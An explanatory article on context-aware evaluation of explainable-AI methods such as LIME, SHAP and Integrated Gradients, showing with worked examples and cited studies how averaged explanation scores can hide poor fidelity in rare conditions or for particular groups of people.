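# Context-aware evaluation of explainable AI: how average explanation scores can hide failures in particular conditions

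## What does an explanation metric measure, and what can its average leave out?

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of machine learning concerned with explaining the outputs of models too complicated for people to read directly. For example, a credit model may pass dozens of facts about an applicant through thousands of decision trees, and a loan officer who sees only the final number cannot tell which facts mattered. An explanation is an account of why the model gave a particular output. Some models produce their own explanations, but more often a separate method generates them after training. Either kind can be wrong, so researchers grade them with explanation metrics, each of which scores one quality, such as how accurately the explanation reflects what the model does.

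In the systematic review *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) found 362 publications that proposed an explanation metric or a variant of one, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. Researchers commonly compute a metric for each case in a test set and publish the mean. That mean can be high even when the explanations are poor for one group of people, one season or one machine setting.

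### A small model and four explanations of it

Take a model that predicts how much electricity an office building will use in a day, in kilowatt-hours (kWh). It has three input features: the number of people in the building, the hours of sunshine, and whether the climate system is cooling or heating. Suppose that training has produced this:

- cooling: use = 300 + 2 × people + 10 × sunshine hours
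- heating: use = 300 + 2 × people − 10 × sunshine hours

Sunshine makes a building harder to cool and easier to heat. The building is in a warm place where 95% of days are cooling days. Cooling days and heating days both average 50 people and 8 hours of sun. The model is a good test case because it is simple enough that anyone can check an explanation against the two formulas.

Many explanations are attributions, which give each feature a number for its contribution to one output. Others are surrogates, simple models that imitate the complex model being explained, either near a single input (a local surrogate) or everywhere (a global surrogate).

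*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME. The method makes many altered copies of one input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple surrogate model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The surrogate is usually linear, and its coefficients serve as the attribution.

Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP compares the model's output for a case with its average output over a set of reference cases, called the background data, and divides the difference among the features. A feature's share is the change in expected output when its value becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known.

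*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduces Integrated Gradients, which moves in a straight line from a chosen baseline input to the actual input and accumulates the slope of the model's output with respect to each feature along the way. The method then multiplies each feature's accumulated slope by the change in that feature, and these products add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the actual input and the baseline.

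Now explain one heating day with 60 people and 4 hours of sunshine, for which the model predicts 380 kWh. (The SHAP rows treat the features as independent of one another, a common simplification.)

| Method and reference | People | Sunshine | Mode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, altered copies all in heating mode | +2 per person | −10 per hour | n/a | n/a |
| Integrated Gradients, from an empty, sunless heating day | +120 | −40 | 0 | +80 |
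| SHAP, all days as background | +20 | +2 | −114 | −92 |
| SHAP, heating days only as background | +20 | +40 | 0 | +60 |

Every row is a correct calculation. Sunshine gets −40 when the comparison is with a day without sun, because 4 hours is more than none, and +40 when it is with the average heating day, because 4 hours is less than eight. The +2 is an average over the possible orders in which SHAP evaluates the inputs. In half of them, SHAP evaluates sunshine before the mode is known, when the day is almost certainly a cooling day and a shortage of sun should lower consumption by 36 kWh. In the other half, the mode is already known and the same shortage raises consumption by 40 kWh. The two effects are large but opposite, so they nearly cancel when averaged into a single explanation.

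Lundberg and Lee proved that only one explanation of the form "base value plus one number per feature" satisfies three conditions: the numbers add up to the output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when its contribution grows in every combination. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, points out that the result holds only once the value function is fixed. The value function is the rule for what the model would output given only some of the features. It includes the choice of background data, which here changes sunshine's attribution from +2 to +40 for the same model on the same day.

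### Fidelity, deletion and stability

The most important quality is fidelity (many papers say "faithfulness"), which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. Fidelity is easy to define for a surrogate because a surrogate makes its own predictions. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) runs the original model and the surrogate on the same cases, compares their outputs for each case, and averages the results. The comparison can be whether the predicted classes agree or how much the outputs differ. It doesn't use the true outcome, so a surrogate that copies a bad model's mistakes has excellent fidelity.

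Suppose the building's engineer uses the cooling formula as a global surrogate for the model. The formula matches the model exactly on cooling days. On heating days it has the wrong sign for sunshine, and on an average heating day it predicts 480 kWh where the model predicts 320, an error of 160 kWh. Over the year, the mean error is 8 kWh, under 2% of the average prediction.

A local surrogate only has to agree with the model near one input. Ribeiro and colleagues noted that this local fidelity does not imply fidelity elsewhere, since a feature that matters near one case may not matter overall. LIME's coefficients for our heating day, though correct for that day, are wrong for 95% of the year.

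Attributions make no predictions, so evaluators have to test them by intervening. They usually remove or replace the features that the explanation ranks highest and measure how much the model's output changes. This change is the deletion score, and a large one suggests that the model does use those features. Dembinsky and colleagues found 75 publications proposing some version of this test. The versions differ in what replaces a removed feature (zero, an average, random noise, or a value from another case), how many features are removed or replaced at once, and whether the evaluator records a single drop or the area under a curve.

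In the building example, the evaluator holds the mode fixed and removes only the higher-ranked of the other two features by setting it to its average. On the heating day, resetting sunshine from 4 hours to 8 moves the prediction from 380 to 340, a score of 40. Resetting the number of people from 60 to 50 moves it from 380 to 360, a score of 20. SHAP scores 40 with heating days as background, because it ranks sunshine first, but only 20 with all days as background, because it ranks people first. A random control, which is an explanation known to be worthless, would choose between the two features by chance and score 30 on average, more than SHAP scores with all days as background.

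On a cooling day with the same 60 people and 4 hours of sun, SHAP with the all-days background assigns −38 to sunshine and +20 to people, ranks sunshine first, and scores 40, well above the coin toss. The method, background data and metric are the same on both days, and only the mode differs. The heating-day explanation is a correct answer to a question about all days taken together, but it is worse than guessing as a guide to what moves the prediction on the heating day itself.

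Published scores differ in whether high or low is good, so anyone comparing them has to check. For the deletion score defined above, high is good. *RISE* (2018), a paper on explaining image classifiers, removes the important pixels step by step and reports the area under the curve of the falling probability. A sharp drop gives a small area, so low is good. In *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) leave the five top-ranked features unchanged, add a little random noise to all the others, repeat this 1,000 times and average the change in predicted probability. Low is good here too, because if the explanation found the features that matter, disturbing the rest should change the prediction little. A more basic concern, which Sundararajan and colleagues raised early, applies to all these tests. The altered inputs may be so unlike the training data that the output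 changes for that reason alone.

The third quality is stability, how little an explanation changes when it should not change much. The term needs a qualifier because researchers vary different things when they test it. Dai and colleagues measure two kinds. For stability under small input changes, they add noise to a case, explain the noisy copies, and sum the absolute differences from the original attribution, feature by feature. For stability across repeated runs, which they call "consistency", they keep the input fixed and rerun the method with new random seeds. Tzionis, Kougka and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LIME Stability via Density-Awareness*, call the repeated-runs kind "stability" and the input kind "robustness". Researchers can also retrain the model and check whether the explanations stay similar.

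A known weakness of LIME is that its explanations can change between runs, because it generates the altered copies at random. Tzionis and colleagues explain that near a curved decision boundary, one batch of copies may fall mostly on one side and the next batch mostly on the other, so the two runs fit different lines. Something similar happens in the building if the copies can switch mode. If a fifth of them land in cooling mode, the coefficient for sunshine is about −6 instead of −10, and if two fifths land there in a rerun, it is about −2. So stability, too, can depend on where in the data a case lies.

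High stability is not evidence of fidelity. A method that returned the same three numbers for every day of the year would be perfectly stable in every sense. Dembinsky and colleagues give a similar example, an explanation that names the same concept whatever the input.

### The average as a weighted sum

A slice is any subset of cases scored separately. It can be a group of people or an operating condition, meaning a describable state in which the system runs, such as heating mode, a load level or a camera type. The aggregate score is the mean of a metric over all test cases, and the conditional score is its mean within one slice.

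The two are tied together by bookkeeping. The aggregate score is the sum of all the case scores divided by the number of cases. Sort the cases by slice before adding, and each slice contributes its number of cases times its own mean. Dividing by the total number of cases gives

aggregate score = p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + … + pₖmₖ

where p is a slice's share of the test cases and m its conditional score. The engineer's surrogate is an instance, with errors in place of scores: 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 160 = 8 kWh.

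The formula requires every case to belong to exactly one slice and the metric to be a mean over cases, which some metrics are not. Balagopalan and colleagues use AUROC as one of their measures of fidelity and say in a footnote that it cannot be written directly as a sum. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so it compares pairs of cases, and some pairs contain cases from different slices. For example, suppose two slices have the same size and composition, and the surrogate gives positives 0.9 and negatives 0.6 in the first slice, but 0.4 and 0.1 in the second. AUROC is 1 within each slice. When the slices are pooled, the second slice's positives score below the first slice's negatives, so a quarter of the pairs are ranked wrongly and AUROC falls to 0.75. No weighted average of 1 and 1 can equal 0.75. The formula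 also fails for medians and correlation coefficients.

When a metric's aggregate score is the average of its scores in each condition, weighted by how common the condition is, a method can rank first despite a low score in a rare condition. Suppose two explanation methods are scored for fidelity on a scale where 1 is perfect. Method A scores 0.90 in a common condition that makes up 95% of cases and 0.30 in a rare one that makes up the other 5%, so its aggregate is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.87. Method B scores 0.85 and 0.70 in the same conditions, for an aggregate of 0.84, so a leaderboard based on aggregate scores would rank A higher.

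| Share of the rare condition | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| 11.1% | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 20% | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 40% | 0.66 | 0.79 |

If r is the rare condition's share, A's aggregate is 0.90 − 0.60r and B's is 0.85 − 0.15r. The lines cross where 0.05 = 0.45r, at a rare share of about 11%. Above that share B is ahead, and at 40% it leads by 0.13. The ranking changes without any individual explanation getting better or worse. The table assumes that conditional scores stay fixed as the mix changes, which may not be true of real systems. Even if they do stay fixed, the ranking depends on the rare condition's share, which has nothing to do with either method.

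The rare condition also has very little effect on the aggregate. If A failed completely there, scoring 0 instead of 0.30, its average would fall from 0.87 to 0.855. If it became perfect there, its average would rise to 0.905. A developer who tunes a method to raise the aggregate score gains nineteen times as much from an improvement in the common condition as from the same improvement in the rare one.

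The weights depend on how the test set was assembled. They may match the mix of cases the system will meet, or they may reflect which cases were easy to collect. They don't measure how much harm a bad explanation does in each condition. In a machine, the rare condition, such as a fault or an overload, is often the one in which somebody will want to read the explanation. Publishing the score for each condition solves much of this problem, because a reader who knows that the scores are 0.90 and 0.30 can work out the average for any mix.

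### Winning everywhere and losing on average

In the example, neither method was better in every slice. If A has the higher conditional score in every slice, and both methods are evaluated on the same test set, then A must also have the higher average. Each slice's share of the test set is the same for both methods, so the difference between their averages is the sum of each share times A's lead in that slice. No term in that sum is negative and at least one is positive, so the difference is positive.

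In a Simpson reversal, one option does better than another in every subgroup but worse overall. This can only happen when the two options are tested on different mixes of cases, so for explanation metrics it would most naturally arise in comparisons across papers. Suppose explanation method A scores 0.90 on easy cases and 0.50 on hard ones, while method B scores 0.85 and 0.40. The paper that introduces A uses a test set with half of each and reports an average of 0.70. The paper that introduces B uses a test set with 90% easy cases and reports 0.805. Someone who copies the two averages into a survey will rank B well above A, even though A scores higher on both kinds of case.

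This error most obviously arises from using different datasets, but it can also occur within a single dataset when a method returns no explanation for some inputs and the evaluator averages over the rest. If the missing cases are mostly hard ones, the method is in effect scored on an easier test set. For this reason, any average should be reported with coverage, which Dembinsky and colleagues list as a separate quality and which measures whether a method gives an explanation for every case.

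### How far the average lies from the worse-off group

With just two groups the weighted sum yields a short identity. Let the worse-off group have share p and score w, and the other group share 1 − p and score b. The aggregate score is pw + (1 − p)b. Subtract w:

aggregate − w = pw + (1 − p)b − w = (1 − p)(b − w)

The average exceeds the lower-scoring group's fidelity by the gap between the two groups' scores multiplied by the higher-scoring group's share. For method A, this is 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57, which equals the average of 0.87 minus the lower score of 0.30. For method B, it is 0.95 × 0.15, or about 0.14.

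The smaller the worse-off group, the closer its members' error comes to the full gap in explanation quality between the two groups. When that group's share is 5%, a member who relies on the published average overestimates the quality of their explanations by 95% of the gap. A member of the larger group who does the same underestimates it by 0.03, too little to notice. When the groups are equal in size, members of both are off by half the gap.

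Balagopalan and colleagues define a measure for each side of the identity, and they found non-zero gaps in real data on people. Their maximum fidelity gap from average is the aggregate score minus the score of the worst-off group. Their mean fidelity gap amongst subgroups is the absolute difference in score, averaged over every pair of groups. With two groups, the first measure can never exceed the second, but with more groups it can, sometimes by a lot. If four of five groups score 0.90 and the fifth, with 2% of the cases, scores 0.60, the worst-off group is 0.98 × 0.30, or about 0.29, below the average. The mean gap is only 0.12, because four of the ten pairs differ by 0.30 and the other six don't differ at all. Those six pairs lower the mean gap, much as the cases in the four higher-scoring groups keep the aggregate score close to 0.90.

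### Bad cases inside a good slice

The score for each condition is also an average. Method A would average 0.90 in the common condition if every explanation there scored 0.90, or if nine in ten scored 1 and one in ten scored 0. In the second situation, the failures would make up 9.5% of all test cases, almost twice as many as the rare condition contains, and a table of average scores by condition would not show them.

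The mean score limits how many cases can score poorly. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the mean is m, the share of cases scoring t or less is at most (1 − m)/(1 − t). A mean of 0.90 therefore allows up to 10% of cases to score 0, or up to 20% to score 0.5.

Explanation scores can vary widely around their average. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) reports insertion tests, which reverse the deletion test by adding important pixels one at a time to an empty image. A higher score is better, and scores were averaged over 100 samples per dataset. On ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, the best method averaged 0.50 and LIME averaged 0.34. The paper lists 0.26 and 0.25 beside these means, presumably as standard deviations. If so, the score for a single image typically differed from its method's mean by more than the two means differed from each other.

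Quantiles address this directly. The 10th percentile is the score that nine cases in ten reach or exceed. It is 0.90 in the uniform version of method A's common condition, but would be 0 if slightly more than a tenth of the explanations scored 0. The share of cases below a minimum score would also work, but someone must choose the minimum, and Dembinsky and colleagues observe that few metrics have a clear threshold for good quality. They mention the worst case as an alternative to the mean when a metric compares explanations over many inputs. This standard is strict, and a single unusual case can determine the result.

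Quantiles, like means, need to be computed separately for each condition. The 10th percentile of explanation scores over a whole test set can look acceptable even if the explanations fail on every case in a condition that makes up 5% of the set, because those cases can all fall below the 10th percentile.

The score for a single test case is often itself an average. Tzionis and colleagues add noise to each case five times, compare each new explanation with the original, and average the five differences to get the case's score. They then average these scores over 10 to 50 cases. If one of the five explanations differs sharply from the original, that difference has a weight of only one fifth in the case's score, even before the results are split by condition.

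### Averaging the explanations themselves

Analysts average explanations as well as scores, to get a picture of a model as a whole. This creates a different problem, because attributions can be positive or negative, and opposite ones cancel. Fidelity scores on a scale from 0 to 1 are never negative, so good scores can outweigh a bad one but not cancel it.

The mean SHAP value is the clearest example. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give a feature's attribution as its weight times the difference between its value and its average value. Those differences average zero over the background data, so the mean attribution is also zero, whatever the weight. In the building example, the mean SHAP value for people is zero at 2 kWh per person and would still be zero at 200 kWh. The common remedy is to take absolute values before averaging, which preserves the size of the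 effect but loses its direction.

Partial dependence plots have a related problem. To draw one for sunshine, an analyst sets sunshine to 0 hours in every row of the data, averages the model's predictions, then does the same for 1 hour, 2 hours and so on, and plots the averages. In the warm climate, with 95% cooling days, the line rises by 9 kWh per hour of sunshine. That is close to right for cooling days but has the wrong sign for heating days. In a milder climate, where half the days are heating days, the line is flat at 400 kWh. A reader would conclude that sunshine has no effect on the model's predictions, even though each hour shifts every prediction by 10 kWh. Separate plots for the two modes show the effect of each hour correctly, as +10 kWh on cooling days and −10 kWh on heating days.

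Some scores let positive and negative errors cancel. Balagopalan and colleagues use a signed mean error in one of their comparisons, and a surrogate that predicts 80 too high on half the cases and 80 too low on the other half would score zero on it. This score would be useless as a general measure of fidelity, but they keep the sign because they want to know whether a surrogate distorts the difference in average prediction between two groups.

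Checking fidelity case by case will not reveal a misleading plot. In the milder climate, LIME could be exactly right on every day of the year, with a coefficient of +10 per hour of sunshine on each cooling day and −10 on each heating day. Its aggregate score and both conditional scores would be perfect, but its mean sunshine coefficient would be zero.

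## What do recent reviews mean when they ask for evaluation in context?

Researchers who write about explanation metrics often ask for evaluation "in context". The phrase covers three different demands, and researchers who use it are usually not asking for conditional scores. The office building example shows how the three demands differ.

In recent reviews, evaluation in context can mean three things. The first is task fit, which means choosing a test that suits what the user is trying to do. An engineer looking for a fault in the model needs to see every influence on a prediction, while a tenant querying a bill may want only the largest. The second is disclosure, which means stating how the evaluator obtained the score. SHAP scored 20 or 40 on the same heating day depending on the background data, so either score is hard to interpret without knowing which data the evaluator used. The third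 is conditional scoring, which means computing the same metric separately for each condition, such as cooling days and heating days.

A team can meet two of these demands without meeting the third. For example, it could test its explanations with working engineers and publish every setting, but still report one average over a year in which 95% of the days are cooling days.

### Fitting the test to the user's task

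Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, developed the version of task fit that later writers have built on. They define a context as a situation in which someone seeks an explanation for a particular purpose, such as debugging a model or deciding whether to follow its advice. They object that researchers propose hundreds of explanation algorithms a year, often without saying what the algorithms are for, and then judge them on faithfulness and stability alone. Using human participants doesn't necessarily solve this problem, because some studies ask people which of two explanations is "better" without specifying the purpose.

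The idea builds on earlier work. In 2017 Doshi-Velez (also one of Liao's co-authors) and Kim sorted evaluations into those with real users doing real tasks, those with people doing simplified tasks, and those with only computed metrics and no people. Liao and colleagues accept that researchers often have the resources for only the last two kinds. They want researchers to choose among these simpler tests by asking which qualities of an explanation matter in the intended use. For instance, someone using a decision aid needs to notice when the AI is likely to be wrong, so a good explanation should convey uncertainty. A popular simplified test, in which participants look at an explanation and predict the model's output, doesn't measure whether the explanation conveys uncertainty.

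Liao and colleagues compiled evaluation criteria and typical usage contexts from the literature, then ran two surveys on how important each criterion is in each context. One went to XAI experts from both AI and human-computer interaction. The other presented scenarios to crowd workers, who stood in for the users of an AI application. The priorities depended on the context, and experts and end users saw the criteria differently. Liao and colleagues call the work a first step. The surveys collected opinions about imagined situations, and such surveys can show that people want compact explanations, but not whether those explanations help them.

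*Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025) reports on a seminar where 20 researchers tried to turn this approach into reusable experiments. They started from Liao and colleagues' criteria, which they found too technical and which included too few human measures, such as trust, reliance and the joint performance of person and AI. They then matched criteria to uses. An auditor needs to understand the system and needs explanations with high fidelity, stability and coverage, but joint performance is irrelevant. A developer trying to improve a model mainly needs to know whether it improves more with explanations than without them, and end users' satisfaction matters less.

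### A more realistic fraud experiment

Testing an explanation method on a more realistic task can change the conclusion about whether it helps. In 2021, Jesus and colleagues had three professional fraud analysts review online purchases and concluded that explanations made the analysts more accurate. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2024), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same merchant and analysts, but made it more like the analysts' actual job.

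The merchant's model gives each purchase a risk score from 0 to 1,000. The system approves purchases below 500 and declines those above 617. Analysts review the ones in between and a small proportion of others that client-specific rules flag. The earlier experiment had resampled the data so that half the purchases were fraudulent. Amarasinghe and colleagues restored the actual rate among reviewed purchases, 15%. They let analysts escalate doubtful cases to a senior colleague, as they can at work, and raised the number of purchases in each arm of the experiment from 200 or 300 to 500.

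They also replaced accuracy with percent dollar regret, the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions lose:

regret = [sum of (β + δλ)v over rejected legitimate purchases + sum of αv over approved frauds] ÷ [sum of (1 + λ)v over all legitimate purchases]

Here v is the value of the purchase and λ is the customer's expected future worth as a multiple of v. β is the probability that a wrongful rejection loses the sale, and δ is the probability that it loses the customer. The weight α is the cost of an approved fraud relative to its value. Suppose λ is zero and a rejected sale is always lost. Out of $10,000 in legitimate purchases, wrongly rejecting one of $20 then adds 0.2% to the regret and wrongly rejecting one of $2,000 adds 20%, although both mistakes lower accuracy by the same amount.

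The explanations showed the six features with the largest attributions. They came from LIME, TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP for tree-based models) or TreeInterpreter, another attribution method for such models. Two placebo arms showed randomly chosen features or plainly irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the purchase's timestamp.

| What analysts saw | Dollar regret | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Seconds per decision |
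|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79.2 |
| Data and risk score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51.3 |
| Data, score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 67.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 65.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 57.7 |
| Data, score and random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56.3 |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 62.2 |

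Amarasinghe and colleagues found no evidence that the explanations were useful. Regret was lower with random features than with any of the three real methods. LIME had both the highest accuracy and the highest regret in the table, so a researcher who measured only accuracy would have judged it the best method.

With TreeSHAP explanations, analysts were 16 seconds slower and no more accurate than with only the purchase data and risk score. Without this comparison, TreeSHAP would have looked helpful, because analysts were about five points more accurate and 12 seconds faster with it than with the purchase data alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise a well-known 2018 study of anaesthesiologists for lacking a score-only arm. The doctors worked either unaided or with both a prediction and its SHAP explanation, so nobody can tell how much the explanation contributed.

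The experiment used only three analysts, who went through the stages in a fixed order (data, then score, then explanations), so practice or fatigue may account for some of the differences. Its failure to find a benefit does not show that there is none. Several things also changed at once from the 2021 experiment, so we cannot tell which change explains the difference in results.

The table also shows why even a realistic task needs conditional scoring. Accuracy is about 82% in every arm that includes the risk score, but 85% of the purchases are legitimate, so accuracy mostly reflects how analysts handle those. Among the frauds, analysts caught 49% with the score alone and 38% to 41% with a real explanation added. The difference may be noise, since 15% of 500 is only 75 frauds and ten percentage points is seven or eight of them. But if it is real, overall accuracy hides a failure on the cases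 analysts are there to catch.

Resampling matters for the same reason. With LIME, analysts wrongly rejected 8% of legitimate purchases, against 12% with the score alone, and this is why LIME comes out ahead on accuracy at the real fraud rate. Apply the same error rates to a test set that is half fraud, and the score alone wins by about 69% to 65%. (Analysts who met fraud in every second case would probably behave differently, so this is only an illustration of the weighting.)

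### Stating what the evaluator did

Dembinsky and colleagues give each of their 41 groups of metrics a level of "contextuality", which describes how far the evaluator has to intervene in the model or the data to compute the metrics. Despite its name, the level does not indicate how sensitive the metrics are to the circumstances in which people use the system.

| Level | What the evaluator does | Groups of metrics | Example |
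|---|---|---|---|
| I | Examines the explanation and the input, without the model | 13 | Count the features in the explanation |
| II | Observes the model's outputs or internal activity | 13 | Compare a surrogate's predictions with the model's |
| III | Changes the input | 7 | Compute a deletion score |
| IV | Changes the model | 6 | Randomise the model's parameters and see whether the explanation changes |
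| V | Uses specially prepared data or models | 2 | Test on data built so that the right explanation is known |

None of these levels refers to an operating condition. A deletion score is at level III on both cooling and heating days. The scale also runs opposite to what its name suggests. A practitioner looking for "highly contextual" metrics would end up with levels IV and V, which are for judging a method in general. Dembinsky and colleagues say that only levels I to III give information about explanations in the setting where people use them.

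Disclosing the level helps readers know which problems to look for, because each kind of intervention can go wrong in its own way. If two features carry the same information, removing one may not change the output, and the deletion score will wrongly indicate that the feature didn't matter. If the evaluator retrains the model without a feature, the new model may work differently from the one that needed explaining.

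The review was published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in January 2026. Dembinsky and colleagues went through 1,459 papers, read 866 of them in full, and selected 362. They classify the metrics by seven desired qualities. Fidelity is by far the most popular, and 18 of the 41 groups of metrics measure it directly. None of the seven covers differences in explanation quality between groups of people or operating conditions.

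Dembinsky and colleagues exclude two properties that are relevant to evaluation in context. The first, called "context" in an earlier and widely used list of twelve properties, is how relevant an explanation is to a particular user. They leave it out because it is too subjective to measure without asking users. They also leave out fairness, on the grounds that it concerns the model's behaviour rather than the explanation. That is right for the usual question of whether a model treats two groups alike, but it doesn't cover a fidelity gap. A surrogate can imitate a model that treats both groups alike well for one group and badly for the other, in which case the fault lies entirely in the explanation.

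### Who asks for conditional scores?

None of the five works discussed here makes conditional scoring of explanation metrics a main recommendation, though three come close. These works are not a survey of the field, but they include its largest review of metrics and the paper that shaped the discussion of usage contexts.

Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, call for "context-sensitive" metrics. They mostly mean metrics suited to a sector, since hospitals need explanations detailed enough for clinical decisions, while banks care more about compliance and audit trails. But a benchmark built for one sector can still average over different operating conditions. A cardiology benchmark can average over old and young patients, or over two brands of scanner, as easily as a general one can.

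But Seth and Sankarapu also want metrics to assess how stable explanations are "under various conditions, including adversarial inputs and data changes", and they want consistency across environments. This is the closest any of the five comes to conditional scoring. Stability here should mean that fidelity holds up across conditions, and checking that requires a fidelity score for each condition. It should not mean that explanations stay the same. In the building, the effect of sunshine reverses between cooling and heating, so an explanation that did not change would be wrong in one of the two modes.

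Two of Liao and colleagues' criteria point towards evaluation in context. Completeness is whether an explanation generalises to many of the AI's recommendations, and they note that researchers can measure it by coverage or generalisability across subgroups of a dataset. Coverage alone would not be enough, since a method can produce an explanation for everyone in a subgroup and be wrong about all of them. Translucence, which they describe as under-explored, is whether an explanation states its limitations, including the conditions under which it holds. It also depends on conditional scoring, because researchers can't justify labelling an explanation "valid for cooling days only" unless they have tested it on cooling days and on other days.

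For developers, the seminar participants similarly list knowing where an explanation would not hold. In one of their planned experiments, nurses decide which patient should get a free intensive-care bed, first alone and then with an AI's ranking. Some of the nurses see the ranking with an explanation. The AI is right 80% of the time, and the seminar participants plan to report the nurses' performance both overall and separately for correct and incorrect recommendations.

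An overall success rate can rise even when explanations lead people to follow more of an AI's mistakes. Suppose an AI is right in 80% of cases. Without explanations, nurses choose correctly in 90% of the cases where the AI is right and 50% of those where it is wrong, for an overall rate of 82%. Explanations make the AI more persuasive, and the two rates become 98% and 30%. The overall rate rises to 84.4%, but nurses now choose wrongly in 70% of the cases where the AI is wrong, up from 50%.

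This split divides human decisions, rather than scores on an explanation metric, by whether the AI was correct, which nobody knows at the time. A nurse can't tell beforehand that today's recommendation is wrong, whereas an engineer can see that the building is in heating mode. Splitting by correctness can show that explanations encourage over-reliance, but a warning label has to be based on conditions that users can recognise.

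The seminar's plan for auditing a hiring system shows how easy it is to overlook differences between groups. The audit is meant to find out whether the system is fair, and the participants list fidelity, stability and coverage among the measures, but they don't suggest computing any of them separately for different groups of applicants. If the explanations were less accurate for one group, the auditors would have the worst evidence about people they might be trying to protect.

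### The objection that context destroys comparability

One worry is that nobody will be able to compare results if everyone evaluates explanations for their own users, tasks and conditions. Comparison is already difficult. At the seminar, Timo Speith presented early findings from a review of 160 publications, which had proposed nearly 250 properties for evaluating XAI systems. Seth and Sankarapu complain that studies use different metrics and that this slows progress. They add that when an evaluation leaves choices open, researchers can adjust the settings until the result suits them.

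They also present the opposing view that universal metrics are unrealistic because medical imaging and financial auditing need different things from an explanation. As a compromise, they prefer core benchmarks for widely accepted qualities such as fidelity and robustness, with extra metrics for each field.

The objection is a strong one against task fit, because percent dollar regret is a good measure for a merchant but meaningless in a hospital, and no conversion between fields will fix that. Conditional scoring is different because the metric doesn't have to change. An evaluator can compute the same deletion score for every case, then publish the mean for each slice alongside the overall mean, so the overall comparison is still available.

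Publishing scores for each condition can even make methods easier to compare. In the earlier example of two papers with different mixes of easy and hard cases, method B had the higher average although method A was better on both kinds. With separate scores for easy and hard cases, a reader could calculate that B would average only 0.625 on A's test set, which was half easy and half hard, compared with A's 0.70.

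Two papers' results on "hard" cases are comparable only if both papers define "hard" the same way. Researchers in one field could agree on which slices of the data to use, as they already agree on datasets, but a slice such as heating days has no counterpart in credit scoring. Scores on slices are also less precise because they use fewer cases. A condition that makes up 5% of a 500-case test set has 25 cases, too few to distinguish two methods with similar scores. Researchers could also choose slices that favour their own method, which is a reason to name the slices before computing the scores and to record them in a standard reporting format.

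The same formula can measure different things in different slices. A deletion test might replace each day's sunshine with the yearly average, which is ordinary in summer but perhaps impossible in midwinter. The winter score would then partly measure how the model reacts to weather it has never seen.

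## Are explanations less accurate for some groups of people?

In 2022 two research teams computed explanation metrics separately for men and women, or for different racial groups, and both found differences. In these early studies, the teams used small models and tabular data (rows and columns rather than text or images) and repeated each experiment only five times.

### Surrogates that fit one group better than another

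Balagopalan and colleagues asked how closely surrogates imitate a model for each group. They used four datasets that are common in fairness research:

- Adult: 48,842 people, predicting whether income exceeds $50,000, compared by sex
- Law school: 20,427 students, predicting who passes the bar exam, compared across five racial groups
- Intensive care: 21,139 patients, predicting who dies, compared by sex
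- Reoffending: 6,150 defendants, predicting who reoffends, compared across two racial groups

On each dataset they trained a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability, and a neural network with one hidden layer. Neither the models nor the explanation methods were given the sex or race used to compare groups. LIME and SHAP explained single predictions. The other two methods were global surrogates, which approximate the whole model: a generalised additive model, which adds up one curve per feature, and a small decision tree.

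Their simplest measure of fidelity is the share of test cases in which the surrogate and the model predict the same class, with a probability cut-off of 0.5. They used it to compute the two measures introduced earlier. The largest gap from average is the overall fidelity minus the lowest fidelity for any group, and the mean gap between groups is the average difference in fidelity over every pair of groups.

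The table shows the results for the neural networks in percentage points. In each cell, the first number is the largest gap from average and the second is the mean gap between groups.

| Dataset | LIME | Additive model | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 6.9 / 20.6 | 0.8 / 2.4 | 1.1 / 3.4 |
| Law school | 21.4 / 12.2 | 13.5 / 7.3 | 11.5 / 7.4 |
| Intensive care | 0.8 / 1.4 | 1.2 / 2.2 | 1.1 / 2.0 |
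| Reoffending | 0.9 / 2.4 | 0.2 / 0.6 | 0.9 / 2.3 |

Anyone who looked only at LIME's overall scores would have seen little wrong. Measured by AUROC, its overall fidelity was 95.7% for the Adult network and 93.5% for the law-school network, and it exceeded 85% in all but one of the eight combinations of dataset and model. (The paper's introduction puts the gaps between groups at up to 7%, which is far below the largest accuracy gap in its own tables.)

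Most of the gaps were small, though. Neither of LIME's gaps exceeded 2.4 points in the other six combinations, which include all four logistic regressions. LIME fits a linear model, so it unsurprisingly approximates a logistic regression well for everyone.

The law-school figures also depend on whether the training data is rebalanced. About 95% of the students passed the bar, and a model trained on the raw data predicts a pass for almost all of them, so Balagopalan and colleagues rebalanced the training data to half passes and half fails. Without rebalancing, LIME's mean gap between groups for the neural network fell from 12.2 points to 2.9, but the decision tree's gap in AUROC rose from 5.8 to 21.7.

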